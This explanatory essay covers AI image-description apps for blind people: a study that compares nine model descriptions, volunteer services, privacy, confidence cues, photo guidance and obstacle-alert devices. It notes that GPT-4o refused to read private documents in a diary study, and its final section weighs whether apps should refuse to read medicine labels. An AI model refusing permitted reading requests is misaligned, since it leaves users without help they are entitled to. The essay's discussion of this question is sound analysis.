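Someone who compares several apps has to run each one and remember what it reported. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a prototype that automates this. It sends the photo and the request to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits the nine descriptions into separate facts and groups those about the same thing.

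The prototype can present the results in three ways:

- a list of all nine descriptions
- a merged description that joins conflicting versions with "or" and can give the support for each, so that a table top might be marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%)
- a short summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on, and what only one of them mentions.

Fifteen people tested the prototype, nine totally blind and six with some light perception. All had used apps of this kind before. Each judged descriptions of nine images, which the researchers had chosen because they were hard. Some were maps or charts, some were poor photos, and some raised questions of taste, such as how a room looked. Participants heard a single description for three of the images, had the list for another three, and had the merged description and the summary for the remaining three. They had four minutes per image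 to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or merely opinions.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong claims flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

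Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims, including false alarms and opinions, with the merged description and summary as with a single description. The number of flagged claims that really were wrong or speculative rose about fivefold, from 18 to 91. False alarms made up 22% of the factual claims flagged with a single description and 13% with the merged version, so participants were not simply flagging everything.

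However, nine descriptions contain more claims than a single description, and so more errors to find. The study counted how many claims people flagged, not what share of the errors they caught, so its results don't show that someone who catches 10% of the errors in an ordinary description would catch 49% with this system. A fairer test would count only the errors in the one description the person would otherwise have received.

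The reasons people gave for their flags are the best evidence that the method works as intended. With a single description, 13 of the 24 flags were for missing detail and five were for tentative wording, both poor signs of error. One participant trusted a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums because it didn't use words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. With the list, 97 of 101 flags were for inconsistencies, as were 112 of 118 with the merged version.

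This also suggests that the method would miss an error that all the models share. The summary would list it as a point of agreement, and one participant said she felt "pretty secure" about those. This is an inference, since the study didn't test shared errors, but the "grito" example shows that they occur. Because models can share errors, 56% support for marble doesn't mean a 56% chance that the table is marble.

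Disagreement between descriptions can also make users doubt a correct claim. One participant questioned whether a map showed Romania because only some of the descriptions mentioned it, though it was there.

Lower trust was appropriate for these nine images. The study included no easy images, so it doesn't show whether people would still trust reliable answers.

Most participants liked the system. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, and 13 said the list was too much to take in through a screen reader, which reads everything in order. One pointed out that he could use the disagreements to decide what to feel for. If one model described a medicine bottle as square and another as round, he could pick it up and find out which was right. He would then trust the mistaken model less, although it might still read the label correctly.

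### Volunteers and paid interpreters

A sighted person can settle many questions that a second model can't. Be My Eyes connects users with untrained, unpaid volunteers, while Aira charges for help from trained interpreters. Most of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used at least one of these services as well as AI.

An AI app usually answers within seconds and at any hour, while reaching a volunteer depends on someone being available. *Munir*, a 2026 paper on smart glasses, mentions both availability and privacy as drawbacks of relying on volunteers. Calls may be getting easier to make, since Disability World (2026) reports that ordinary-looking sunglasses can now call a volunteer, which leaves both hands free.

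Once connected, a human helper can be quicker than an app at awkward tasks. When one participant pointed a phone at a computer screen to get a password, the Aira interpreter gave directions to move left, right or closer. With an app, the participant might have taken several photos without learning what was wrong with them. Callers can also ask a helper follow-up questions, such as whether "blue" means dark or light blue. Be My AI accepts such questions too, but it answers them from the same photo.

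A trained interpreter should give better directions than a volunteer who has never done it before, but it doesn't follow that either reads small print more accurately than a current model. Comparing their accuracy would require giving people and models the same photos.

Guiding someone through a building is even harder. *Indoor Navigation Challenges for People With Visual Impairments in a Clinical Setting* (Puri, Annan and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants still preferred human help in complex areas, though many said they would use AI guidance if it were reliable.

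Privacy is a reason to prefer the app. A volunteer who reads out a letter about a debt learns of the debt, and live video may also show the room. Someone reading a medical test result may not want anyone else to know it first. Hong and Kacorri suggest such concerns may partly explain why most of their participants reviewed their photos alone. Only three of the 12 asked a sighted person nearby, and one used a remote service. The researchers also mention a wish to manage without help, which may matter even when the content isn't sensitive.

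Be My AI keeps photos private from volunteers and relatives, but it sends them to OpenAI. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants trusted their father more than the company. The father showed the participant where to point the camera on a utility bill so that the photo included the amount due but not the account number.

AI can also be least dependable with people's most private documents, because models sometimes refuse to read them, as GPT-4o did in the diary study.

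### Whether people heed the warnings

Be My Eyes and Google warn against using their apps for some risky tasks, but many people seem to use AI for such tasks anyway. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, nearly half of respondents relied mostly on AI alone to read medicine labels. When Chen and colleagues let participants try the prototype on their own images, 14 of the 18 images involved high-stakes matters, including healthcare, navigation and the path of a tornado. This is weaker evidence because participants were testing a system designed to expose errors.

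Some people limit themselves to safer uses. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study mostly used AI when little was at risk or when they already had the information. Another advised beginners not to test an app on anything that could harm them if the answer was wrong. Both seem to have learned this from the apps' mistakes. None of these studies compared people who had seen a warning with people who hadn't, so it isn't known how much the warnings change what people do.

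A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so even people who read it can't use it to tell which reading of a label to doubt. An accurate cue attached to each answer could help them. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a December news report on a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, the major commercial systems lack both such cues and alerts that interrupt the user about a hazard. The review proposes dividing the work between person and device according to the task.

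The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about confidence ratings. One said they would take a rating of 80% as a signal to find a person to read the document. Another was too busy to want explanations and cared only whether the app worked. A third objected that the app has no original to compare its reading with, so it can't measure its own accuracy.

The third objection is partly right. An app can't check its reading against the page, but developers can test how often its readings are right at each level of confidence. Many confidence signals have done poorly in such tests. An unreliable signal could do more harm than none, since high confidence in a misread dose might persuade someone not to call a pharmacist.

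### Help with taking the photo

Better photos prevent some errors, so the user doesn't have to detect them. Apps already offer guidance on taking photos, but much of it assumes that the user can picture the frame. Seeing AI's document mode reports which edges of the page are visible. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* explained that if the app mentions the top left corner, the camera is too far left and must move right. The app doesn't say how far, so another participant kept losing one edge while looking for the other.

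Participants wanted to be told which way to move the camera. When the words on a medicine bottle ran out of view, they wanted to hear "rotate right". Google's Guided Vision now gives spoken directions such as "pan right", which partly meets this request.

An app can also help users by telling them when it doesn't know the answer. The app in Hong and Kacorri's experiment said "Don't know" 216 times. In 119 of those cases the participant turned the product to show another side, and in 29 they moved the camera to do so. Participants changed nothing in only ten cases. None of the participants claimed expertise in machine learning, but most of their responses were sensible.

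The app gave this answer when its top confidence score was below 0.4 or when its scores were spread widely over the possible names. About a quarter of the names it did give were still wrong. A stricter threshold would have prevented some of these errors but would also have required more photos.

Scanning a barcode also avoids guessing, because the app looks up a number in a database and returns no result if the product isn't listed. One participant spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a drink from a Mexican shop before Seeing AI reported that it couldn't recognise the product. This was frustrating, but the app didn't name the wrong drink. Such failures happen more often with products that are uncommon in the United States.

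### Hazard alerts and other sensors

A white cane finds most fixed obstacles on the ground. It misses branches, signs and other things at head height, and moving obstacles are even more dangerous, according to *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion Solutions for Blind and Visually Impaired*, a 2023 review. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* cites a survey of more than 300 people in which 13% had head injuries at least once a month.

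The 2023 review found that commercial navigation apps didn't detect obstacles, and it recommended that they hold back most notifications other than hazard warnings while the user is walking. The December 2026 review shows that the main products still don't prioritize hazards this way. The 2026 paper *SENSEYE* reports that OrCam MyEye, a small camera that clips onto glasses, reads text and identifies products but doesn't actively warn of obstacles.

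A randomised trial shows that alerts can prevent collisions. Blind people and people with severe sight loss wore a chest-mounted camera that detected things they were about to hit during four weeks of ordinary walking. Physician's Weekly explains that the device switched at random between warning the wearer and recording hazards silently. The researchers could therefore compare each person's collisions with and without alerts on similar days, which is much better evidence than comparing people who chose to wear the device with people who didn't. The alerts reduced the rate of collisions by 37%, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Collision warning device developed for visually impaired patients* (2021), but most collisions still happened. The researchers came from the institute that was developing the device.

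An alert has to be short. McBride (2016), in *Sonar Glasses*, describes glasses with an ultrasonic sensor that warns of obstacles at head and chest height through a vibration near the temple or a sound. Such a sensor sends out a pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of sound × echo time / 2

The basic model detects objects up to 6 feet (1.8 metres) away, and the echo from that distance returns in about 11 milliseconds. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second would have a second and a half to stop. A ten-word spoken warning takes about two seconds, so they would hit the object before the warning ended.

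The sensor measures the distance to an obstacle but doesn't identify it, so it can't misidentify a branch as a sign. But the glasses aren't suitable for use in rain, and people use them with a cane or guide dog, not as a replacement for one.

Mobilio, an experimental app from Harvard University, runs on a phone worn on the chest and uses sensors that many phones already have. According to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, it combines the camera, satellite positioning and motion sensors, plus LiDAR, which measures distance with light, if the phone has it. A computer-vision model finds pavements and crossings in the camera's view. The developers trained the model on pictures taken from a pedestrian's position because most street pictures are taken from cars, and models trained on those often misclassify what walkers need.

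Mobilio guides the user with beeps that seem to come from the left or right. It measures how closely the user follows the beeps and adjusts them to suit that user. Beeps can't contain an invented sentence, but the vision model could still mistake a road for a pavement.

Nine blind people and five with low vision tried using a cane with Mobilio and with Google Maps. On an outdoor path they were 13% faster with Mobilio and needed about 72% fewer spoken corrections, according to Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026). On an obstacle course they touched obstacles 41% less often but took about 17% longer. Harvard's own account leaves out the slower time, although many people would accept going slower to touch fewer obstacles.

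Google Maps gives directions along streets but doesn't guide walkers around obstacles such as benches, so it was easy to beat at obstacle avoidance. The developers say that Mobilio needs tests on more routes, in different weather and over longer periods. Tests on a community path and an obstacle course also can't show whether Mobilio would be safe to follow across a busy junction.

### Should apps refuse dangerous questions?

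Companies could go further than warnings and make their apps refuse to read medicine labels or describe road crossings. One argument for refusing is that wrong answers sound exactly like correct ones. Hong and Kacorri's participants missed half of the errors, though most thought errors were easy to spot. In the diary studies, users trusted the newer model more, although its answers about text and graphics were often wrong. People can't make an informed choice about a risk they underestimate this much. Errors may also harm other people, such as a child with a nut allergy whose parent asks an app about a biscuit.

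However, adults often make choices with imperfect information. A sighted person may read a dose in bad light or without glasses, and nobody stops them. A model that refuses to read any medicine label also withholds the correct readings, so someone who only wants to tell painkillers from hay fever tablets would lose a useful tool. A company that sets such a rule assumes it can judge the risk better than the person holding the box. Alharbi and colleagues argue that designers should treat blind people as experts who have learned to work with technology's faults.

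Whether an app reduces mistakes depends on what the person would do without it. Suppose someone has two medicine boxes that feel the same and would otherwise pick one at random. An app that is wrong 5% of the time cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 5%. If the same person would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist who is wrong once in 1,000 calls, using the app makes a mistake 50 times as likely. (These figures are invented.) The user knows which situation they are in and the company doesn't, which is a good reason to leave the choice with the user, provided that the app gives honest error rates for reading doses and an easy way to reach a person.

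The argument is weaker for street crossings. Pedestrians seldom lack all other information, because they can listen to the traffic, wait, or ask a passer-by. A pedestrian who acts on a wrong answer also has no time to get a second opinion. An app could reasonably describe the crossing but refuse to say that it is safe to cross.

People who take a medicine regularly can often ask a pharmacist to read the box once and then put a Braille sticker on it themselves, so they no longer need a photo to check the dose.
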